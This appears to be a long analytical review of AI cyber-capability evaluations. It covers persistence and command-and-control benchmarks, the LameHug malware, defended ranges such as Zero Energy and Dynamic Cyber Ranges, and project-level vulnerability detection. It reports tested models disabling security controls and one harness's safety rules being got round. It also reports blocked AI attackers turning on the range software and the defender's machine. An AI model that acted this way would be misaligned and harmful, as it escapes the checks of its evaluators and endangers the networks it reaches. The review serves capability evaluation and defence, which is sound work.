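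The prompt may explain why so few footholds failed later. It specifies which of the system's built-in mechanisms the AI should use. Many of these mechanisms exist to keep software running through restarts, so once an AI sets one up correctly, much of the work of making the foothold last is already done. A real intruder would also have to realise that their access might not last and choose a way to keep it, but CyberPersistBench tests neither skill.

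One task shows why the levels are better than a simple count of passed checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked up what its account could do, read a helper script that it had permission to run, and completed the task. Kimi K2.6 never looked up its permissions or wrote the file it needed, and it achieved nothing. One point per check would still have given it two points, one because the harness had revoked the old access and one because the company's own service was still working.

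### What affects the persistence scores

Success varied widely between categories. On average, the models succeeded in 40.0% to 47.5% of tasks in the categories for accounts, services, startup and application components, but in only 19.2% of those involving scheduled or event triggers and 16.3% involving execution-flow hijacking.

Chen and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty service usually produces an error at once, while a faulty scheduled task may do nothing until it is due to run. This is plausible, but the categories also differ in other ways, and some contain few tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K2.6 each completed only two of the 16 execution-flow hijacking tasks (12.5%). An evaluator could test the explanation by letting the AI trigger scheduled events immediately and seeing whether its score rises.

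The highest reported score, 44.8%, comes from GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, but it excludes 22 tasks that the harness's safety rules blocked in all three attempts. If those tasks count as failures, the score falls to 39.9% (81 of 203), below the 42.4% that the same model achieved in the standard harness. The 39.9% figure better estimates what an ordinary user could do with Codex, while 44.8% is closer to what an attacker could do after getting around the safety rules.

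All these scores count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so scores for a single attempt would be lower. But each attempt was limited to 40 turns, compared with 300 in ExploitBench, and some models might do better with more. Chen and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's Mythos models, which scored very high on the exploitation benchmarks, so 42.4% is not a good estimate of the best that AI could do in September 2026.

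Security controls sharply reduced the models' success rates. Chen and colleagues ran 128 of the tasks with and without controls such as signature checks and restrictions on which containers may run. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 40.6% to 13.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 40.6% to 10.9%, and Kimi K2.6's from 18.8% to 5.5%. The models often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and repeated it with small changes, but in some successful runs they disabled the control. No defender watched or responded during these tests.

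### Holding several machines at once

Another 65 tasks in CyberPersistBench come closer to testing command and control. The AI enters through one machine and has to establish persistence on others that it can't reach directly. It must work through management software or a series of relays, sometimes with login details that expire or work only once.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted on at least one target machine in 67.7% of these tasks but on all of them in only 23.1%, and it completed 16.9% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 also acted on at least one target in 67.7% but completed 27.7%, so a test that ended at the first target would have given the two models the same score.

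GPT-5.6-Sol completed 19 tasks and GLM-5.2 completed 18, but they did well on different kinds of task. On tasks involving management software that enforces a specified setup, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 40.0% of the time and GLM-5.2 22.5%. On tasks that required working through a chain of relays, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 13.3% of the time and GLM-5.2 46.7%. The relay figures are consistent with two and seven successes out of 15 tasks, so the difference may be partly luck. If it is real, an evaluator who used only one type of network could easily misjudge which model is more capable.

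These tasks test coordination during setup. After the AI finishes, the evaluator checks whether each foothold survives, but the AI doesn't have to keep directing the machines.

### What a full C2 test would measure

A sound test would start where those tasks end, with the AI already in control of several machines, each running a harmless program that can receive instructions. Over several hours, the AI would get a series of jobs that need different machines, such as collecting a file from one and comparing it with a file on another. Meanwhile, the evaluator would restart machines and cut connections without warning.

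The simplest measure is the number of jobs the AI completes. The evaluator could put a new random value in each job to prove that the instruction arrived, as Chen and colleagues do in their checks. The evaluator should also record how long the AI takes to notice that it has lost a machine and to regain contact, because an AI might lose the file server in the first hour and spend the rest of the test making plans that depend on it.

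Benchmarks also need to report results for each machine. Suppose an AI sends 20 instructions to each of five machines and 80 of the 100 arrive. It may have lost one machine at the start and kept perfect control of the rest, or it may have an unreliable connection to all five. Losing one machine might ruin an attack that depends on it, while unreliable connections might only slow the attack down.

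The third measure is how long the AI can operate before defenders notice. Measuring this requires a monitored network with ordinary traffic, since almost any connection would stand out on an empty one. Detection needs its own score because frequent contact helps attackers notice when they have lost access to a machine, but also gives defenders more traffic to detect. Failed attempts also matter because they might alert defenders, but 3CB counts a task as solved if any of at least ten attempts succeeds.

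Neither CyberPersistBench nor AgentCyberRange measures all three. CyberPersistBench tests survival well and coordination in part. AgentCyberRange includes restarts and, in some ranges, a simulated defender, but it does not separately score whether the agent keeps control.

MITRE's OCCULT framework (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing), begun in spring 2024, at least aims to measure detection. Missotten and colleagues describe three kinds of test: multiple-choice questions about attack scenarios, analysis of artificial data from a Windows network, and multi-step attacks on simulated networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025), the team can also measure how an AI adapts over time and what traces of its activity a defender could detect.

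OCCULT's networks are simulated, and there is some disagreement about how realistic they are. Marissa Dotter, a lead AI engineer at MITRE, told the magazine that the simulator should be indistinguishable from a real terminal. Missotten and colleagues object that it simplifies the low-level workings of computers and restricts the AI to predefined actions. This could matter a great deal for persistence, because the largest losses in CyberPersistBench came when a real operating system did not accept files that looked valid. A simulator that left out low-level details might not reproduce those failures. Chen and colleagues also note that OCCULT doesn't specifically test whether a foothold survives disruption. A simulator could still be useful for testing how an AI divides its attention between machines, which depends less on low-level details.

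### LameHug and the human operator

When Guo and colleagues reviewed attackers' use of AI in early 2025, they found AI used for persistence and for most of the tasks they classed as C2 only in research papers. In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team reported on LameHug, malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 that used a language model during an attack. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer on MITRE's OCCULT team, said there was no public example of such malware when the team began preparing a talk on the subject.

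The LameHug malware arrived by email from a compromised account. It contained descriptions of tasks in ordinary language instead of ready-made malicious code. It sent these descriptions to a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the model turned them into commands for the infected computer. A security scanner that examined the file would therefore not have found the usual malicious code. The malware's dependence on an outside AI service was also a weakness.

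Russo called the operation "fairly primitive" and thought it was probably a trial. His team had already built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory. People had scripted all of the control in advance, and the model handled only the low-level work of writing commands, without deciding what the attack should do next. LameHug is therefore good evidence that attackers have put a language model inside malware, but it isn't evidence that AI can take over command and control.

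Attackers also have little need for AI to build the channel, because ready-made C2 software exists. Guo and colleagues assess AI by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the threat from existing methods. By that standard, a high score for setting up a connection would be very weak evidence of added risk, since an attacker could do the same with an existing tool. This is a strong objection to 3CB's C2 task and to any test in which the AI has to recreate such software.

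This objection is much weaker against a test of how the AI uses the software. A C2 tool carries instructions, but someone still has to read the replies, decide what to do next and notice when a machine has stopped responding. Russo argues that this need for human attention limits the scale of attacks. He expects attackers to use several AI agents that make their own decisions, so that people only have to set the overall strategy and can pursue many targets at once. Such agents wouldn't depend on a single line of communication, which could make an attack harder to stop by cutting off one server.

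Russo's argument was a forecast in August 2025, and LameHug does little to support it. An evaluator could test it by giving the AI a standard C2 tool and comparing how many networks one person can attack at once with the AI's help and with the tool alone.

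## Testing attacks against networks that defend themselves

On most of the cyber ranges described so far, no one reacts when an AI scans every machine, guesses thousands of passwords or keeps repeating a failed exploit. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alert. It therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The ranges that AISI described in July 2026 had the same limitations.

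A range like this overstates how reliably an AI can finish a long attack, because the AI can retry without being cut off. Suppose each noisy action has a 2% chance of making a defender cut the intruder off. After 100 noisy actions, only 13% of attacks would still be running (0.98¹⁰⁰). Many models waste actions, as the command-line runs on MHBench showed.

The range also doesn't measure stealth. A model that is easy to detect on an undefended network may be unable to hide, or it may just have no reason to. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores evasion separately and suggests that it doesn't improve automatically with other attack skills. On single tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%.

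### Defences an evaluator can switch on

Evaluators can add defences in stages, each closer to what an intruder would meet in a well-run organisation. The first stage is to harden the settings, which at the land surveyors' would mean updating the document reader, removing the saved password from the bookkeeper's laptop and limiting which machines can reach the file server. These defences stay the same whatever the intruder does, yet the protections in ExploitGym and the security controls in CyberPersistBench each cut the tested models' success by about two-thirds or more.

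Endpoint protection is software on each machine that blocks files and behaviour it recognises as malicious. It might stop the fake invoice from installing the remote access program, but the intruder could change the program and try again.

Decoys give the intruder something false to find. Some only waste the intruder's time, like the many machines in AgentCyberRange that lead nowhere. A honeypot is a decoy that also raises an alarm. The surveyors could set up a second file server that no employee uses, so anyone who logs in to it is almost certainly an intruder.

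With automated response, an alarm can trigger actions across the network. Software might disconnect the laptop as soon as it contacts an unfamiliar server, or lock the bookkeeper's account. Human defenders can do the same, and can also phone the bookkeeper to ask whether she logged in at three in the morning.

### Zero Energy

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has the first two kinds of defence. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find their own way through a network that, unlike The Last Ones, has no route planted by its designers.

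The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate work, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing the users, computers and permissions of a Windows network, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it. Separate forests make it harder for an intruder who controls one to take over the others. According to Help Net Security, the company also reserves a workstation for its most powerful accounts, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs endpoint protection.

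AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no passwords for it. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account.

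| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The "five hours" in Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took nearly three times as long.

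AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, still a very high rate. But all the runs took place on one network, so they are much better evidence that the model can repeat an attack than that it could break into a different company's network.

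### How the test conditions affected the result

The models had an easier start than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. The models still had no passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the access was probably not enough by itself. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

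Some Windows protections were also off, including Credential Guard, which makes login secrets harder to steal by isolating them from the rest of the system. AISI disabled these protections because they worked badly on a range whose virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A run with the protections on and the updates installed would be a fairer test of a hardened network.

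AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public could not expect the same results from the released versions. This was the right choice for measuring the models' capabilities, since an attacker might bypass the safeguards or obtain a model without them.

The most important limit for a test of defences is that nobody responded to the attacks. The endpoint protection could block an action, but no security operations centre, person or AI was there to investigate an alert, disconnect a machine or change a password. Even the fastest run would have given a team several hours to act, if something in it had raised an early alert.

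Other conditions made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up, and no person steered them. The network had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in real companies. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it might be more secure than many live business networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

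Different evaluations use "hardened" for different targets, so two results that seem to conflict can both be true. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardened network every time, yet Irregular found that the same model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The word also appears in the threshold for "Critical" cyber capability that OpenAI's *path to astra* quotes. A list of the protections that were on, with their versions, is much more useful than the label.

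### The NCSC's reading

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh called the results a significant step up, but said they did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks on their own.

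That judgement rests on both Zero Energy and the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees in British organisations, many of which are presumably worse than those in the simulation. This is a sensible way to use a range result, because if a model can get through a network that is better protected than most, the range's lack of human defenders is less reassuring for firms that have none either.

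Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours. According to Diario TI, he expects attacks like these to be detectable. But detection only helps if defenders react in time, and a range that doesn't respond to attacks can't test whether they would.

He also predicted that open models, which anyone can download, would match the Astra models during 2027, reasoning that they trail the best models by four to six months. This prediction is less certain. When AISI reported how far open models lagged, it warned that its result could not be used to predict whether they would repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models are a further jump beyond those.

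### Decoys and alarms in AgentCyberRange

Some of AgentCyberRange's eight networks have the defences that Zero Energy lacked. Liu and colleagues added honeypots, antivirus software, tools that monitor each machine for suspicious behaviour, and a simulated operator who reacts to the intruder.

The AI systems were better at getting past defences that blocked them than at avoiding detection. When a machine's defences blocked a malicious file, some systems changed the file until it got through. But they also triggered honeypots and left warning signals behind. The AI gets an immediate error when a file is blocked, but no feedback when it sets off a silent alarm. An evaluator could test whether this explains the difference by telling the AI each time it sets off an alarm. Chen and colleagues offered a similar explanation for failures with scheduled tasks in CyberPersistBench.

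A single success rate would hide this difference. AgentCyberRange's main score counts only the machines the attacker takes over, so taking one over quietly earns the same credit as doing so while alerting the whole company, unless the simulated operator then stops the attack.

### What happens when an AI defends the network

The most direct way to measure a defender's effect is to run the same attack with and without the defender. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and AI agents as defenders. The defenders could change settings, watch the logs, block addresses, replace passwords and isolate machines.

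The first tests used two networks from MHBench, and the attacker had one hour to capture as many flags as possible. The table shows the results with Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender. The costs are for the defender only.

| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Defender's cost | Flags lost, 30 machines | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 of 30 | About $2 |
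| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | $11 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

Defending a single machine did little good. In the small network, the agent secured one of two web servers within five minutes, but the attacker got in through the other, which had the same flaw. An agent that controlled the whole network stopped the attack completely and cheaply.

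The defenders achieved the zeros for the large network by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, which a real company would regard as an outage. CyberPersistBench rejects an attack that breaks the machine's legitimate services, and a defended range should apply the same rule to the defender.

Most of the defence also took place before the attacker had achieved anything. Opus 4.6 needed between 4 and 15 minutes to secure the small network, while an attacker facing no defender took 29 minutes to capture its first flag. These runs therefore mainly show that an AI can apply good settings quickly, and are weaker evidence that it can deal with an intruder who is already inside.

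The measure of defensive success also overstates what defenders achieve. It counts every flag the attacker failed to capture, including the ten in the large network that the attacker missed even with no defender. A defender placed on a database machine that the attacker never reached scored 33%, although it prevented nothing.

### Defenders on larger ranges

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two professional training ranges, one imitating a technology company and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had the network's plans and passwords, access to the monitoring systems and a 30-minute head start. A second defender used alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

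| Range | Defender | Length of run | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
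| Two organisations | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None | 22 h 18 min | All 15, and one more |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

At the technology company, Opus 4.6 replaced the staff's passwords and blocked the attacker's address, but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, found a new administrator password in its records and took over the domain. Testers could not have found this mistake, which human teams also make, on a range without a defender.

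Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the defender tripled the time to compromise and cut the number of machines lost from 11 to 6. But they compare one defended run with the more successful of two undefended attacks. In the other undefended run, the attacker also took only 6 machines, because some workstations crashed. The defender probably did slow the attacker, but the evidence that it reduced losses is weak.

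On the range with two organisations, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48 minutes. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get round the blocks and failed. Comparing this with the full undefended attack again overstates the defender's effect, because that attack took about 48 hours over several sessions to take everything. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took 3 machines in about four hours.

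The alias2-mini defender also lost no machines on this range, although much of its work was misdirected. It put firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the organisations' firewalls, and watched the internal network while the attack took place elsewhere. Most of the protection came from strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were there from the start, so an evaluator who saw only the score would have given the defender too much credit.

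Fast detection wasn't enough either. At the technology company, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But alias2-mini left the monitoring system's passwords unchanged and later locked itself out, and the company lost as many machines as it did with no defender.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* summarises the attacker's success against defenders as 0% to 55%. That range excludes alias2-mini's failure at the technology company and the agents that guarded one machine, against which the attacker captured up to 70% of the flags. The experiments establish that a defender can change the outcome, but don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

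### What each defence costs

Hardened settings take a long time to design but are cheap to reuse, because every model faces the same obstacles. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $2,000 in total, based on the median cost per run. The settings also go out of date, and some, like Credential Guard, may not work properly on a simulated network.

Endpoint protection also makes tests harder to repeat because vendors keep updating it. If an evaluator tests one model in June and another in December, the second may face a better product. Freezing the version keeps the comparison fair but makes the test less realistic over time. Decoy machines are cheap and behave the same way every time, but they lose their value if a model learns from published material which machines are decoys.

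AI defenders cost little by comparison, about $1 to $63 an hour in the MHBench experiments. The expense comes from repeating the runs, which is necessary because the attacker and the defender both behave differently each time. One failed attack is compatible with a true success rate of up to 97.5%. Ten failures in ten runs would lower that limit to about 31%.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because better models will improve both attack and defence. This is an advantage over a fixed range, but it makes scores harder to interpret. If an attacker's score falls from one year to the next, the attacker may have got worse or the defender may have improved. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by using a frozen defender for comparisons over time and running a current one alongside it.

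AI attackers may also attack the test itself when defenders block them. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests, some blocked attackers targeted the software that ran the range and the defender's machine. The evaluator has to isolate both from the attacker.

Human defenders are the most realistic option and by far the most expensive. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would occupy one analyst for about 185 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs at its median speed would take about 470 hours. Defenders also learn from each attack, so the evaluator would need new teams or new networks to keep the runs comparable.

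For most evaluations, the best value is a hardened network with monitoring that records every alert, and a second set of runs that adds a frozen automated defender. Human teams are worth using in a few runs with the strongest model, mainly to check whether the automated defender is a reasonable substitute for them.

### Scoring detection beside success

Separate totals for success and detection don't show how many attacks succeeded undetected. If an AI reaches its goal in six of ten runs and the defenders detect eight of the ten attacks, the number of successful, undetected attacks could be zero, one or two. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs fell into each of the four combinations of success and detection.

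Timing matters as much as the count. If *a* is the time of the first useful alert, *r* is how long the defenders take to act on it, and *g* is the time at which the AI reaches its goal, the defenders have a chance to stop the attack when

a + r < g

If a 15.4-hour run on a network like Zero Energy raised its first useful alert after two hours, a team that acted within an hour could stop it. A firm that looked at its alerts 14 hours after the first one would be about half an hour too late. An evaluator with a log of alerts can make this calculation for many response times without paying any defenders.

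The result is only an estimate, because an attacker that loses a machine may find another way in, as the attacker at the technology company did after the defender blocked its address. A response can also fail, or the defender may have locked themselves out. Checking the calculation requires some runs with a real response.

The evaluator should also score the detector and include false alarms on ordinary traffic, because a detector that raises an alarm at every connection would catch every attack but be useless. The defender's result should include how long the organisation's services stayed available.

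The evaluator should run the test both with and without telling the AI that defenders are watching and that detection counts against it. If the AI is much quieter when told, it could also have been quieter on undefended ranges, so its scores there are a poor guide to how easily a real security team would notice it.

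## Testing whether AI can find a flaw and its cause in a whole project

Defenders can also remove a flaw before anyone attacks it. If the maker of the surveyors' document reader had found and fixed the missing length check before releasing the program, the fake invoice would not have worked.

An AI system could judge whether a given function is vulnerable, search a whole project for flaws, locate the faulty code, or explain why the flaw exists. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. Several benchmarks have tested project-level detection since Zhuo and colleagues called it a gap in February 2026. Root cause analysis, the other defensive gap they named, is still largely untested because most benchmarks check where an AI says the flaw is, but not why it says the flaw exists.

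### One crash and four tasks

Suppose three functions in the document reader handle images. `read_header` takes the image's length from the file and calls `unpack_image`, which calls `draw_row`. The fake invoice contains a false length. `read_header` and `unpack_image` pass it on without crashing, but `draw_row` copies too much data because it uses that length, and the program crashes at line 310. The mistake is at line 43, where `read_header` accepts the length without checking it.

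An AI that sees only `draw_row` can't tell whether the function is safe, because that depends on whether its callers check the length. With the whole project, the AI can trace the length back to the file. But it first has to notice that the length matters, in a program that may handle thousands of other values.

The table shows how three possible answers would do under three ways of scoring:

| The AI's answer | Names the crash line | Names a line that the fix changes | Explains the cause |
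|---|---|---|---|
| Line 310 copies too much data | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Line 43 uses memory that the program has released | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Line 43 never checks the length from the file | Fail | Pass | Pass |

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) calls the place where the unsafe operation happens the trigger site, and the code that developers have to change the patch site. An AI that names line 310 gets full marks from a benchmark that scores the trigger site, even if it only copied the line number from the crash report. If all three functions are in one file, it also gets full marks from a benchmark that scores only the file containing the patch site.

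Repair tools face this problem too. The system in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) ranks the functions most likely to contain the bug and instructs the AI to look above the crashing function for the origin of the faulty data.

### Judging one function at a time

PrimeVul, a large collection of C and C++ functions, is one of the best-known tests of whether AI can recognise vulnerable code. In 2025, Guo and colleagues reported that the best models reached an F1 score of only about 30% on it. F1 combines precision, the share of an AI's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of the real flaws that it reports:

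F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guo and colleagues identified two faults in the labels of PrimeVul and similar benchmarks. Some functions are vulnerable only under conditions that the excerpt doesn't show, as with `draw_row`. Others contain several flaws but are labeled for only one, so an evaluator who compares the AI's reasons with the label could mark a correct answer as wrong. Most of these benchmarks also take single functions from a few projects.

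PrimeVul had already improved on older collections by using better automatic labelling and removing exact duplicates, according to *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026). But more careful labelling can't supply the missing context, because the correct label for `draw_row` depends on code outside the function.

F1 can also hide a complete failure to tell safe code from unsafe code. PrimeVul includes 5,480 pairs, each made up of a function before and after a fix. An AI that called every function in those pairs vulnerable would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 67%, without telling the two versions apart in any pair. Evaluators can avoid this by giving credit only when the AI judges both functions in a pair correctly. Zhuo and colleagues list a best score of only 12.9% for PrimeVul but don't name the measure, and the choice of measure may explain the low score.

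More context helps only if the AI uses it well. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gave the coding agents Codex and Claude Code entire repositories and let them choose what to read. They still tended to call vulnerable code safe, especially when the flaw depended on the order of events, such as using memory after the program had released it.

### Eleven tools on whole projects

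In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough comparison of project-level detectors. They first tested the tools on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. They then ran them on 24 current open-source projects or modules, including parts of the Linux kernel, which had an unknown number of flaws. The agents were given the type of flaw to look for but not its location.

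Five of the tools were specialised detectors, which use a language model within a fixed procedure, such as tracing how data moves through the code. Two were general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which choose for themselves what to read. The other four were traditional static analysers, which look for known patterns in code without running it.

The table gives results for six of the tools. All the specialised detectors in the table used GPT-5.4. The totals differ because some tools don't support every language or type of flaw.

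| Tool | Kind | Known C/C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | False warnings on current projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | General agent | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 9 of 44 |
| Claude Code | General agent | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 103 of 131 |
| RepoAudit | Specialised | 2 of 110 | – | 395 of 414 |
| IRIS | Specialised | – | 33 of 105 | 211 of 268 |
| INFERROI | Specialised | – | 33 of 50 | 338 of 352 |
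| CodeQL | Traditional | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 704 of 829 |

The general agents did far better than most of the specialised tools. With GPT-5.4, the specialised tool RepoAudit found 2 of the C and C++ flaws, while the general agent Codex found 66. Testing the model only through RepoAudit would have greatly underestimated its ability to do this work. A stronger model didn't help the specialised tools find many more flaws. IRIS found 43 with GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4, although its precision improved in most categories.

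The results on known flaws may overstate the models' ability, because the flaws and their fixes are public and could have been in the training data. The test on current projects has less of this problem, since 21 of the 24 used code from after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs.

Li and colleagues' study has a different weakness, because it used Codex to decide which warnings were false, although Codex was one of the tools compared and came out best. Human reviewers checked 621 of Codex's labels and found 94% correct. They sampled up to five true and five false warnings for each tool and project, which should have covered all 44 of Codex's own warnings, so its low false-alarm rate is probably not just the result of biased labelling. But the 94% is an average over all the tools, and even three or four wrong labels would noticeably change the false-alarm rate of a tool with nine false warnings.

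A benchmark of known flaws can also underrate a tool that finds new ones. To keep the work manageable, Li and colleagues counted a warning as false if it concerned a file with a known flaw but didn't match that flaw. They acknowledged that some of these warnings might be correct. *SWE-Test* (2026) likewise argues that recall, the share of known flaws that an AI finds, is a biased measure of its ability because nobody can list every vulnerability in a code base.

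### Why the agents missed flaws and raised false alarms

Most of the agents' misses in C and C++ came from failing to recognise an important function or failing to check every place that used it. In one Linux example, a function reserves memory through a Linux-specific call, then returns early without releasing it. Both agents searched the file of more than 17,000 lines for suspicious calls but overlooked the one that reserves this memory.

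Li and colleagues then gave four of the tools a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory. Out of 50 memory leaks, Codex found 45 with the list, up from 34 without it. Claude Code rose from 40 to 48, CodeQL from 3 to 28, and RepoAudit from none to 24. The list didn't point to any particular flaw, yet it prevented most of the agents' failures. Benchmark designers should therefore report any hints they give tools about a project, even general ones.

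Li and colleagues also classified 5,896 false alarms by cause. In 63% of them, the tool had treated harmless code as relevant to security. In another 15%, it had stopped before reaching the function that would have shown whether the code was safe. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in a function that returned early without releasing memory, but the calling function detected the error and released the memory. Here the reason the code is safe lies in another function, which is the reverse of the problem with the document reader.

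Those percentages mostly reflect the tools that raised the most false alarms. IRIS with GPT-4 accounts for 1,640 of the 3,734 cases in which a tool misread harmless code. Claude Code's 103 false alarms had a different mix, with 42% from misreading harmless code and 19% from stopping too early.

Codex may have raised fewer false alarms because it checked more before reporting. It used its tools 32 times for each warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code.

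Claude Code cost less per warning than Codex, $1.77 compared with $2.93, but more per correct warning because its warnings were less reliable. Dividing each tool's total cost by its number of correct warnings, 28 for Claude Code and 35 for Codex, gives about $8.30 and $3.70 respectively. These figures don't include paying anyone to check the false warnings.

Li and colleagues conclude that project-level detection with language models is expensive, but the specialised tools had the most extreme costs and run times. RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged $173 per project and once cost $1,248. LLMDFA with GPT-4 averaged 33 hours per project. Codex averaged $5.38 and 15 minutes, and Claude Code averaged $9.67 and 13 minutes. A software maker could afford to run either agent on every release, though paying people to check its reports would probably cost more.

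### How much the AI is told

Zhuo and colleagues' claim about project-level detection was a little too strong even when they made it, because CWE-Bench-Java already had 120 vulnerabilities in complete Java projects. That benchmark supplied most of the Java flaws in Li and colleagues' study. Three benchmarks from August to October 2026 extend this work to other languages, but they give the AI very different amounts of help.

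VulnGym, from August, gives the AI the most information. It contains 184 security advisories for 23 open-source projects, and the AI receives the project and the advisory's description of the flaw. The AI must identify where outside input enters the program, where the flaw takes effect, and the path between the two. Both end points must be within five lines of the reference answer. The test therefore measures whether the AI can locate a flaw that someone has already described.

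Even so, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash running in the open-source harness OpenHands, located only 7 of the 31 hardest advisories. The same model located 3 when it ran in Claude Code, but a difference of four cases could easily be luck. Ji and colleagues didn't test the leading American models on these cases.

Priyanshu and colleagues' VLoc Bench, from September, gives the AI only a general description of one type of weakness, such as failing to clean up input to a web page. The AI must return the files that contain the flaw, and the benchmark compares them with the files the developers' fix changed. Across 500 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 had the highest average F1, at 0.229. In 38.4% of the tasks, no system found a correct file.

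These scores look much lower than the recall of 60% or more that agents achieved in Li and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that VLoc Bench allows only 15 commands per task. In Li and colleagues' test on current projects, Codex used its tools an average of 59 times per project and Claude Code 113 times. VLoc Bench also covers 147 types of weakness instead of eight, and scores whole sets of files. VLoc Bench is a reasonable test of quick searching, but it probably understates what an agent could find in an hour.

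VLoc Bench then gives the AI the repaired version of each project, where the correct response is to report nothing. GPT-5.5 reported at least one file in 72% of the repaired projects. Antares-3B, a small model trained to locate vulnerabilities, almost matched GPT-5.5 at finding the right files but reported something in 97% of the repaired projects. GPT-5 Nano reported something in only 13%, but its F1 score on the vulnerable versions was 0.024.

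A high false-alarm rate in this test isn't conclusive, because a repaired project may contain another flaw of the same type, and an AI that found it would lose credit. The benchmark also marks an AI correct if it runs out of commands without answering. But some of the difference from the agents that leaned towards calling code safe may be real, because an AI told to look for a particular weakness may be more inclined to report one.

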